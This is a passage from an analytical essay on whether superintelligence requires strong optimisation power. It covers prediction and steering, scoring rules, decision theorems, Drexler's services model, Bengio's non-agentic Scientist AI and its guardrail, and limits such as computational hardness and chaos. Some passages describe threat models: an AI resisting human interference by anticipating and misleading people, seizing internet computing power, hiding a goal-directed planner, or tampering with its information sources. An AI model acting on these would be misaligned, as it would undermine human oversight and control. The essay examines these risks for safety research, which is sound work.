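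By 2010 Searle was stating his conclusion in terms of consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the original argument does not directly support that conclusion, and someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness.

The argument about superintelligence does not need to settle that dispute. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so whatever the room lacks does not affect its answers. A machine without grounded concepts, however, fails when the situation changes. The argument therefore uses "understanding" in a sense close to Jilk's, and treats accurate prediction as one sign of it. Jilk does not require consciousness for understanding, and argues that a machine could form a concept of itself without being conscious.

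Muehlhauser and Helm's "machine superoptimizer" need not be sentient or understand anything in Searle's sense. They chose the term to avoid the associations of the word "intelligence", which vary between cultures. Chinese people, for example, tend to include perseverance in their idea of intelligence. If a superoptimizer's goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, its power gives no reason to expect that it will be honest, decide that it has made enough, or be persuaded by a moral argument.

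### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about chosen outcomes). In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that there is an objective standard for good predictions but none for where to steer.

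Suppose a program has to predict the colour of the sky, and a training algorithm rewards it in proportion to the number it gave to the right answer. The program will learn to give every colour an enormous number. Even if the numbers must add up to 100 per cent, the program will score higher by overstating the chance of the most likely colour. If blue has an 80 per cent chance, reporting 80 per cent for blue and 20 per cent for grey scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while reporting 100 per cent for blue scores 0.8.

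The logarithmic scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate. It rewards the program according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the program reports a probability *q* for blue, its average score is

0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*)

The expected score is highest when 0.8/*q* = 0.2/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.8. An honest report of 80 per cent has an average loss of 0.72 bits, while a report of 99 per cent has an average loss of 1.34 bits. A claim of certainty has an infinite average loss, because it will sometimes be wrong. Developers use this scoring rule to train language models to predict text.

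Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if nobody can expect to do better than by reporting their true probabilities. Many rules are proper, including the logarithmic rule and the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The logarithmic rule is special partly because it gives a forecaster the same total for predicting the sky's colour and the ground's wetness together as for predicting the colour first and then the wetness given the colour, since the logarithm of a product is a sum. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives a short proof that, apart from changes of scale, the logarithmic rule is also the only differentiable proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened.

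Proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, so Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they conclude that there is, roughly speaking, only one really good way to score predictions. Suppose it rains on nine days out of ten. A forecaster who always says that rain is certain has an average Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.25 of one who always says 50 per cent, because lower scores are better. Under the logarithmic rule the second forecaster does better, because the first receives an infinite penalty on the dry day. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such differences can persist however much data there is, and that people therefore have to choose a rule to suit their purpose. Under every proper rule, however, no forecaster can do better on average than one who reports the true probabilities.

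That agreement is enough to explain why good predictors converge. If two systems have the same information and both keep improving, their probabilities will tend to become more alike, because the same events test them both. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of predicting the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any method that does well will predict blue, grey or the dark of night, and never plaid. If a method still makes a particular mistake, more data and computing power may correct it. The systems need the same information because a general with spies may predict a battle differently from one without, even if both reason perfectly. This pressure to converge doesn't apply to predictions that nobody can ever check.

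Steering has what Yudkowsky and Soares call a free parameter, the destination, which the rest of the theory leaves open. Two opposing generals may be equally skilled and want opposite results, and nobody can judge how well a person ordered a pizza without knowing whether that person likes pineapple. Many steering skills are the same whatever the destination, so an instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will go. More computing power makes a system better at reaching its destination, but it does not automatically make that destination better for anyone else.

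### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Yudkowsky and Soares support the division with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, in which each prize has a known probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four conditions, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
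- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For example, suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75. The theorem would also allow any other ranking of the three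 cities.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is too weak to establish Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that, roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others must either be inefficient or be well described by probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. It takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given, so it does not derive beliefs. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both beliefs and utilities from preferences, but it needs further conditions.

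The forum essay *There are no coherence theorems* points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention inefficiency. The link is usually made with a separate argument, the "money pump". Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would pay a little for each swap and end up where they began, but poorer. The argument is weaker against an agent whose preferences are incomplete. In the essay's example, a person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. If they had found the two equally good, the extra dollar would have made them prefer the egg. Such a person could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But they can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they know which trades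 are coming, this rule never makes them act against their preferences. A capable machine could therefore have gaps in its preferences, and so no utility function, without wasting anything.

The theorem also does not show that real agents meet the conditions. The economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which many people break the independence condition. They prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, even though this second pair is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from each option.

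### Five hard cases

Natural selection optimises without understanding in any of the three senses. Organisms vary, some leave more descendants than others, and nothing in the process represents what a trait is for. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls biologists who expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their own breeding. When experimenters enforced this kind of selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves. Selection is not limited to such solutions, but it cannot reject a bad variant without trying it.

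The same essay describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which steers without understanding. It contains a time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If it is set to accept only heads, a user who tosses a coin will see heads. In the story, someone in a wheelchair uses the pump to get their mother out of a burning building, by making a reset less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has no concept of a mother or a rescue, and it predicts nothing. Yet a pump set to accept only a very rare outcome would score many bits, because it works by trial and error with unlimited attempts. A real machine cannot undo its failures, so it needs a model of the world to rule out most bad actions before trying them. Understanding greatly reduces the number of trials an optimiser needs.

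The chess program Stockfish has a model of this kind, but only of chess. It chooses its moves by working out which positions could follow, so it predicts in order to steer. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that, as with Deep Blue, Stockfish's victory is easier to predict than its moves. But it has no concept of anything outside chess, so strong steering and accurate prediction within one domain are not enough for conceptual understanding.

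The stock market predicts prices without steering towards a goal of its own. Today's price of Microsoft shares is a good guide to tomorrow's, because anyone who knew better could make money by trading until the price changed. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years from Bank of America, but add that practically nobody knows much better than the market about most companies. The market's traders do have goals, though, and its accuracy is a by-product of their attempts to get rich.

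A language model trained only to predict text is harder to classify. The text already exists, so the model's outputs during training can't change what comes next, and the scoring never rewards it for influencing the world. But the people who wrote the text were steering towards goals of their own. To predict the moves in grandmasters' chess games, for example, a model has to give high probability to good moves, so anyone can use it to play chess by making those moves on a board. A pure predictor can therefore supply the skill for steering towards a goal without having a fixed goal itself. Most language models that people use are not pure predictors, because developers train them further to behave in chosen ways.

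Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superhuman predictor would have to steer. Predicting the physical world can require experiments, and a researcher who discovers halfway through building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets has to change the plan. They add that even choosing what to think about next is a form of steering. The point about experiments applies to systems that gather their own data, not to a model that learns from a fixed collection of text, but the point about thinking applies to any system that can decide how to use its computing time. However, a system could direct its reasoning towards an accurate answer without trying to change anything outside itself, so showing that such a predictor is dangerous would take a further argument.

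### Separable parts or two descriptions?

In some machines, prediction and steering are separate parts. A simple chess program has one piece of code that works out future positions and another that scores them. If a programmer reversed the scores, the program would use the same look-ahead to try to lose. A neural network that goes straight from a position to a move has no separate scoring code to reverse. The same internal numbers handle both prediction and steering, and there may be no separate goal that an engineer could remove.

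The theorems are about a machine's preferences, so they do not settle how it works inside. Another reference entry, *Decision Theory*, explains that rational decision makers only act *as if* they maximise expected utility, and need not have the concept of expected utility.

Even as a description, the division into beliefs and desires may not be unique. A person who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely and slightly dislike getting wet, or think rain is unlikely and hate getting wet. Offering bets on the weather might show which. Savage's theorem guarantees a single set of probabilities, but only by assuming preferences over every possible pairing of circumstances and results, including absurd ones such as an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory does not need these absurd options, but it no longer guarantees a single set of probabilities.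 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can fit two sets of beliefs that disagree even about which of two things is more probable. An observer who sees only a system's choices may therefore be unable to tell what it believes from what it wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that real AI systems need not have separate modules for predictions and aims, but argue that minds which work well keep the two apart. Their example is Aesop's fox, which jumps for some grapes, cannot reach them, and decides that they were probably sour. If the fox later refuses to pay a rabbit a pittance to fetch them, it has either wasted energy jumping or missed grapes it wanted. The argument is a good reason to expect capable systems to behave as though their beliefs and aims were separate, but not evidence that they contain two separate parts.

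Prediction and steering are therefore best seen as two descriptions of one system, and only some designs have a separate part for each. If no separate component holds a system's goal, engineers cannot correct the goal by replacing a component. They cannot rely on a scoring rule either, because Yudkowsky and Soares know of no simple measure of how much an AI is trying to steer towards what people want that can't be gamed. Step 3 of the argument requires only that getting better at prediction does not by itself determine what a system steers towards, whether or not the two are separate parts. This could be false if learning what humans value also led a machine to share those values.

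## Whether superintelligence needs strong optimisation power

Step 1 of the argument, that a superintelligence needs strong optimisation power as well as conceptual understanding, can mean three things. It may be true by definition, because if intelligence is efficient optimisation across many domains, as Yudkowsky proposed, then any superintelligence has superhuman optimisation power. It may be a claim about engineering, that nobody can build a machine with superhuman understanding without also giving it strong optimisation power. Or it may be a claim about danger, that a superintelligence without strong optimisation power could exist but could do little good or harm.

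By definition, a superintelligent machine must be able to find good plans, because planning is one of the cognitive tasks that matter. But finding a plan when asked is different from carrying it out. Whether to call a machine intelligent if it only answers questions is a choice of words, and that choice doesn't determine whether anybody could build the machine or whether it would be useful.

*Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* focuses on danger. Its criterion is whether a machine can outwit people, which does not require full generality but does require more than overriding what people want. An airport monorail can carry a passenger who boarded the wrong train away from their destination, and a virus can spread despite every effort to contain it. Neither outwits anyone, because neither achieves complex goals in complex surroundings.

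This criterion leaves out harm a machine does through its users. A terrorist could use an accurate predictor with no goals to find out which pathogen would spread fastest. The predictor would supply most of the skill needed to achieve the terrorist's goal, so the two together would have far more optimisation power than the terrorist alone.

The engineering claim is the most disputed. If it is false, developers could have superhuman understanding without building anything that pursues goals of its own.

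### Why prediction and research might require steering

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a predictor must choose its experiments and lines of thought, which supports the engineering claim. Choosing thoughts alone can take strong optimisation. Suppose only one in a billion possible lines of reasoning would settle whether a mathematical conjecture is true. Finding one takes about 30 bits of optimisation, even if the machine's only output is "true" or "false".

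However, such a search need not extend to the outside world. A chess program can search billions of positions while considering only moves on the board. Experiments are different, because running one means getting the world into a particular state and keeping it there until the results are in.

A search for good answers can also turn into steering if the machine's score depends on events it can influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this risk in its proposal for a machine that only predicts. A machine that maximised the accuracy of its predictions over the long term might do well by making the world more predictable.

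Another argument for the engineering claim starts from the work people want machines to do. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), which researchers at MIRI wrote on their own behalf and not the institute's, considers projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. Such projects have an enormous number of possible courses of action, very few of which succeed, and they run into new and varied obstacles along the way. Nobody can write exact instructions for curing cancer as they can for baking a cake, so the task has to be set by its outcome, for example a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

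The MIRI researchers call a goal consequentialist if actions matter to it only through their results. In symbols,

P(success | future state, actions) = P(success | future state)

Once we know that the patient is cured and unharmed, we can judge that the project succeeded without knowing which experiments led to the cure. But to check whether a machine has followed a rule such as "always be kind", we must look at what it did, and knowing the final outcome adds little.

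They then argue that a machine capable of such projects must behave roughly as if it had consequentialist goals. Otherwise it would have to work out a response to every obstacle in advance. If a project has twenty stages and each can go wrong in ten ways that affect the later ones, it has 10²⁰ possible histories, far too many to prepare for. It takes much less work to store the desired outcome and decide what to do as each obstacle appears. The machine may also follow rules about how to act, and it only has to get back on course towards the outcome often enough to finish.

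The machine must also decide what to learn. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate integrals too hard to calculate directly, and nobody could have taught them these methods beforehand. A human supervisor who understood the problem well enough to choose what the machine learns would hold the project to human speed. One who didn't would just approve the machine's requests, so the machine would in effect direct its own learning.

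This is a good argument that whatever completes a hard project must steer, but it doesn't show that the steering has to happen inside a machine. People steered the Manhattan Project, and they could steer such a project again with far better predictors to help them. The MIRI researchers' main reply is that this would be slow. So they have shown a weaker version of the engineering claim, that a machine needs strong optimisation power of its own if it does large-scale research *much faster than people can supervise it*.

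### Why steering might require human concepts

Jilk defends the other half of step 1, that strong optimisation needs conceptual understanding. He considers only an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which each machine builds a more intelligent successor without human help, and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb fails if too few neutrons split further atoms, or if the first energy released blows the material apart too early. Similarly, an intelligence explosion fails unless each machine aims to design and build something more intelligent than itself and is capable of doing so. Each machine must also be able to prevent people, or earlier machines, from interrupting the work.

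Jilk argues that a machine without concepts similar to ours would fail on both counts. To build better computers, it would need quantum mechanics and extensive practical knowledge about materials and manufacturing. People have recorded this knowledge in words, diagrams and tools, all of which depend on human concepts. A machine that couldn't use these records would have to rediscover much of what they contain, from how objects move to how to refine minerals, without knowing which discoveries it would need. Humans took about 100,000 years to acquire this knowledge. Jilk expects a machine to be faster, but far slower than an "explosion" implies.

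To resist interference, the machine would have to anticipate what people might do to stop it. It could not rely on statistics about their past behaviour alone, because people can deliberately mislead anyone who does. Jilk's example is the care the Allies took in the Second World War to hide that they had broken the Enigma code.

The argument might not apply to a machine that improved only its software, since this would require no knowledge of mining or metals. Jilk replies that a machine confined to its own computer would have no effects on the world to worry about. With internet access, it might take over the computing power available there and do devastating damage, but it would then need people's cooperation to go further. He also can't rule out that reality contains a prodigious shortcut that a differently designed mind would find, though he sees no evidence for one. A machine that took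 the shortcut would still know less about people than people do, which would make it easier to stop.

Jilk's conclusion is narrower than step 1 because it doesn't apply to a superintelligence that people build directly or help at every stage. His first condition also includes an aim, so a machine with excellent concepts but no drive to improve anything would not start an intelligence explosion.

### Specialised services

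K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how people might reach superintelligence without building a superintelligent agent. In his model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, many systems each do a bounded task. A translation service, for example, could become superhuman and remain safe. Developing new services is also a service, so the collection can extend its abilities to almost any task, and automated research can speed up AI progress without any machine rewriting itself. The services might supply agents, but progress does not depend on them.

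Drexler doesn't deny that such systems need strong optimisation, but argues that it can make them safer. Developers who optimise a translator heavily for translation leave little room in it for anything else. People apply this kind of optimisation *to* a system, which is closer to Bostrom's sense of the term than to Yudkowsky's. Drexler also argues that a large engineering design breaks down into separate subtasks that don't resemble an agent's work, and that human clients choose between the results.

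Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues make a related case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that, with limited energy and computing power, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will usually do better at them than one that spreads its resources over everything. Even Magnus Carlsen, they write, is good at chess only by human standards. But they propose aiming for an intelligence that can *learn* to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and they recommend giving it a model of the world to plan with. Those important things include running a company or a military campaign, so a system that met their target could be a strong optimiser. Their paper therefore supports Drexler on specialisation more than on the absence of agents.

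The pressure to turn services into agents comes from customers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes tools, which carry out instructions such as "send this email", from agents, which pursue outcomes such as "increase customer satisfaction". According to the paper, selection favours agents because complex tasks require independent decisions under uncertainty. Somebody has to connect the services, notice when a plan has failed and choose another. If a program does this faster than a manager, a firm that keeps the manager may lose to a competitor that uses the program.

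Drexler replies that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, as opposed to the work of carrying them out. He thinks human oversight is valuable to the client, and that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop without slowing it down. He also admits that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent, that competition may favour appealing advice over good advice, and that the conditions for keeping agent-like behaviour from emerging in the whole system need further study.

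Events since 2019 have gone partly against him. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading companies were concentrating on general agents, which suggests that the commercial incentives to build them are strong. Services might still be able to do the same work, and a firm can use agents for coding while its directors decide what to build. But even a collection of AI systems without a single dominant agent might not stay manageable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI systems as one of four routes to a superintelligence, which it describes as more capable than large organisations of humans.

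### Strong prediction with weak steering

A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a more modest proposal. The reviewer accepts their division of intelligence but thinks developers can raise one part much faster than the other, because much of the recent growth in steering ability came from work specifically meant to produce it. Developers could instead aim for systems that are far better than humans at combining large amounts of evidence, no better than humans in other respects, and myopic, meaning that their only goal is the immediate answer.

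Such systems might forecast which methods of making AI safe would work, which is a narrower job than inventing a new science. The reviewer is about 75 per cent confident that people already have the ideas needed to reach moderately superhuman AI safely, and so thinks this narrower job may be enough. The MIRI researchers expect safety research to require new mathematics, large experiments and much engineering, which would make it a hard task in their sense. The reviewer considers their reasoning coherent but has very different intuitions about which tasks are necessary, and says neither side can offer much more than competing analogies. A predictor with weak steering could do the job if the reviewer is right about what it involves, but if the MIRI researchers are right, anyone using the predictor would soon want something that could also run the experiments.

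Limiting a system's optimisation power would take restraint from developers as well as engineering. A company that could sell a capable assistant would have to sell a forecaster instead, and the proposal includes no way to make it do so.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues have worked out a non-agentic design in more detail. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system can do to the world), and argue that a machine needs all three to pose the main dangers of humans losing control of it. Their "Scientist AI" is intelligent but designed to have no goals, and it can only output probabilities. One part proposes theories that explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to ones that are simple and fit the evidence. A language model learns to continue human text, whereas the Scientist AI treats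 "someone wrote X" as an observation and "X is true" as one possible explanation of it. It can therefore model people who lie or seek power without learning to imitate them.

The training is meant to leave the machine with no preference about what happens after it answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that developers train it on a fixed set of data and never select a version because of the effects its predictions had in the world. A separate check, the guardrail, withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm by more than a set amount.

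To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again in a coordinated way. Very few predictors would do so by chance. The reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, since reliably hitting a tiny target is a sign that something is aiming at it. Bengio and colleagues turn it into a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

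R is the largest fraction of possible predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Nobody has measured C or R for a real system of this kind. The size of C depends on whether, as Yudkowsky and Soares asked, the most efficient way to predict well is to run an internal planner with lasting goals. If it is, training may favour such planners even though nobody rewards them for their effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues argued the opposite in 2025. They said that hidden goals make a theory longer, and ten extra bits of description divide its prior probability by 1,024. They added that scheming uses computing power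 the machine needs for accurate predictions. Their case is persuasive if goals are an addition to a good predictor, but much less so if goals help it predict well. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a planner could in principle exist in parts of the network that the machine can't put into words.

People can also easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent on purpose. A user could repeatedly ask what someone pursuing a given goal would do next, carry out the answer, and feed the result into the next question. This loop would pursue the goal even though the AI itself was unchanged. The 2026 guarantee does not cover such loops, and companies and governments have strong reasons to build them, because agents could bring profit and military advantage. Bengio and colleagues answer that another copy of the Scientist AI could vet each action, and that laws and treaties would also be needed. They hope countries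 will agree on limits more easily if they can get most of the benefits safely. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the kind of mixed system that might result, in which an agent proposes installing a software patch and the non-agentic predictor estimates what would happen if it did.

### Where steering begins in the search for a drug

Suppose a company wants a drug for a disease and has a superhuman predictor. A chemist asks it how likely a certain molecule is to attach to a certain protein. This is pure prediction, so a better answer is just a more accurate one, whether the chemist hopes to cure the disease or spread it.

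The chemist then writes a short program that runs the predictor on a billion molecules and keeps the one most likely to work. If that molecule is the best of the billion, the selection amounts to about 30 bits of optimisation compared with picking one at random. If the predictor is less reliable and the molecule is only among the best thousandth, the selection amounts to at least 10 bits. The program is now steering, because it ranks outcomes and selects one. Nearly all the skill is in the predictor, but the preference is in a line of code that the chemist could change to look for poisons instead.

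Next the company has to find out what causes the disease. Bengio and colleagues propose choosing experiments by how much they are likely to teach:

information gain = H(result) − average of H(result | theory)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose two theories are equally likely, that the protein causes the disease and that it is only a by-product. If blocking the protein in cells would help with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second, the experiment yields 0.53 bits of information on average. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would yield only 0.03. The machine suggests experiments with a high expected yield, and people decide which ones to run.

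This answers part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since a machine can choose good experiments without aiming for a cure. But it is still choosing actions in the world to reach a goal, which is now knowledge. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that such a system might tamper with the sources of its information. They suggest excluding experiments that would do this from its options and having a guardrail reject dangerous ones.

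Running the experiments takes the most steering. Cells die, suppliers run out and patients leave the trial, and each time somebody has to find another way to the same result. If people do this, they keep control of the steering, and the research moves at their speed. The company could save time by letting a program order the materials, then redesign failed experiments, and finally decide which diseases to work on.

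Even a forecast can steer events if people act on it. Suppose the company will cancel its trial if the predictor gives the drug no chance of approval, and will otherwise run it, giving the drug a 40 per cent chance. Forecasts of zero and 40 per cent would both be correct, because the company would cancel the trial after the first and run it after the second. Accuracy alone can't decide between them, so whatever picks the forecast also determines whether the trial happens. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested forecasting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Their later design leaves the choice to separate code, with criteria that people can inspect.

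None of these steps requires the predictor to have a goal, so the engineering claim remains unproven for a machine that only predicts. But in any arrangement that produces the drug, people or software must choose actions that lead to it, and the owners can transfer those choices from people to software one at a time without changing the predictor.

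## Whether there are limits that keep optimisation power near the human level

Step 2 of the argument is that machines can reach optimisation power far above the human level. Nobody in this debate expects that power to be infinite, so a limit would refute the step only if it lay close to what people can already do. Arbital compares a superintelligence to a supernova, whose heat is finite but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

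Physics alone probably doesn't keep optimisation power near the human level. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. A large data centre draws millions of times as much power, and its chips run at billions of cycles a second. Limits that more energy and faster hardware might not remove are more serious candidates.

### Computational hardness

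Suppose a driver wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. Ten cities allow 181,440 different routes and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶, so checking every route soon becomes impractical. Nobody has found a fast method that finds the shortest route for every list. The problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Nearly all experts believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

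Keith Adams bases a sceptical case on such problems in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed. He points out that "intelligence" has no technical definition, whereas results about hardness apply to every possible algorithm, however clever its designer. People run into hard problems everywhere, and so would a superintelligence. If each extra city doubles the work, for example, making a machine a million times faster lets it handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

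However, as *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, the theorems mainly concern methods that give exact answers in every possible case. Most practical problems require less. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways round the theorems, such as accepting a nearly perfect answer or a method that is usually fast. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. They have also found the shortest possible route through one set of 85,900 cities.

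Typical cases can be hard too. One example is 3-SAT, the task of making a logical formula true when each of its clauses mentions three variables. Random formulas with few clauses usually have many solutions, while those with very many clauses usually have none. The hardest random problems lie near the boundary between these two cases, which early researchers put at about 4.25 clauses per variable, according to *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008).

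*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) notes that programs which need exponential time on random formulas still solve a huge variety of industrial ones, including some that helped to validate Intel's Core i7 processor. One popular explanation is that the variables in industrial formulas fall into loosely connected groups. But Mull, Fremont and Seshia proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) that formulas with this structure can still be hard, so it can't be the whole explanation. Nobody knows what makes industrial formulas easy, so nobody can be sure that the problems a superintelligence would face will be easy too.

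The difference between arbitrary and real cases also undermines a claimed proof that producing human-like AI through learning is intractable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) points out that the proof covers arbitrary patterns of situations and behaviour, while its conclusion concerns the particular pattern that humans show. Complexity is still relevant, however. In a forum discussion, *Complexity no bar to AI*, one commenter defends it as a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures how hard it is to get an approximate answer in an average case.

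Computational hardness limits people too, so it cannot by itself keep machines at the human level. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots would need only better rules of thumb than evolution gave us to defeat humanity, not a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems. Small advantages may be enough if they accumulate. In 2016 the best chess program was rated 3358, against Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, which gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

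Adams also suggests using hard problems to confine AI, as cryptographers use them to keep out eavesdroppers, and writes that serious people mostly do not worry about strong AI making cryptography obsolete. But on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Newer post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. Breaking the codes in everyday use is not known to be NP-hard, so the discovery does not change the general theory. It does show that the difficulty of breaking a particular code is an assumption, which may prove false when somebody finds a better method. Attackers can also get past a barrier without solving the mathematical problem. According to Gwern, the US National Security Agency often gets round encryption by stealing keys,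 bugging hardware or exploiting faulty software.

### Chaos and feedback

In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an unlimited intelligence could not predict far ahead. Heninger (2023) works through the example of a pinball bouncing between three round bumpers, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and a gap *L* of 5 cm between them. A ball that arrives slightly off course hits a different part of the curved surface and leaves at a different angle, so it is further off course at the next bumper. After *N* bounces,

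error ≥ (2*L*/*R*)^*N* × initial error = 5^*N* × initial error

An initial error in the ball's position the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so a ball aimed at its centre might miss. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

Better instruments help only a little. Each bounce uses up log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of precision. Improving the accuracy of the launch from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, a millionfold gain, allows fewer than nine extra bounces. Weather forecasts have a similar limit. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local climate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments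 Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the point to stories in which an AI sets off a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow by slightly changing somebody's tone of voice. Chaos makes such plans unreliable for any planner.

These examples assume that the planner acts once and then only watches. A planner that uses feedback control, repeatedly measuring the result and correcting it, only has to predict as far as the next correction. Suppose someone could measure the pinball's position to a hundredth of a millimetre and nudge it just as accurately after every third bounce. The error would grow 125-fold between nudges, to 1.25 mm, and the next nudge would remove nearly all of it. The ball could stay between the bumpers for as long as the nudging continued. This requires close observation and the means to intervene in time, which nobody has for the atmosphere.

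Some chaotic systems can be controlled without any measurement. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum (one rod hanging from the end of another), which a fast vibration can hold upright. Another option is to avoid the chaos. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly expects a capable machine to choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable events.

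People plan successfully despite chaos, so chaos would keep machines near our level only if we had already found nearly all the useful regularities. The continuing progress of science suggests that we haven't.

### Universality, speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone could explain. If so, no machine could have a kind of thought that people could not understand. A machine could only think faster and remember more, and people could use computers to make up the difference.

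But "in principle" assumes unlimited time and paper. A person with a notebook could carry out every step of a chess program's search, but at one position a second, a billion positions would take about 32 years. Gwern imagines an ant that, with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to fill them, might come to understand human civilisation. No such ant exists, and the understanding would ultimately be in the notebooks.

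Greater speed and memory alone would raise optimisation power a long way. A mind like a good engineer's, running a thousand times faster, could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. A developer could also copy it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems matched expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Deutsch's view concerns what people could eventually understand, but in a contest or an emergency it matters more who finds the answer first.

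However, faster thinking helps less when some of the time goes to other things. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow, even instant thinking can make the project at most ten times faster.

### Diminishing returns

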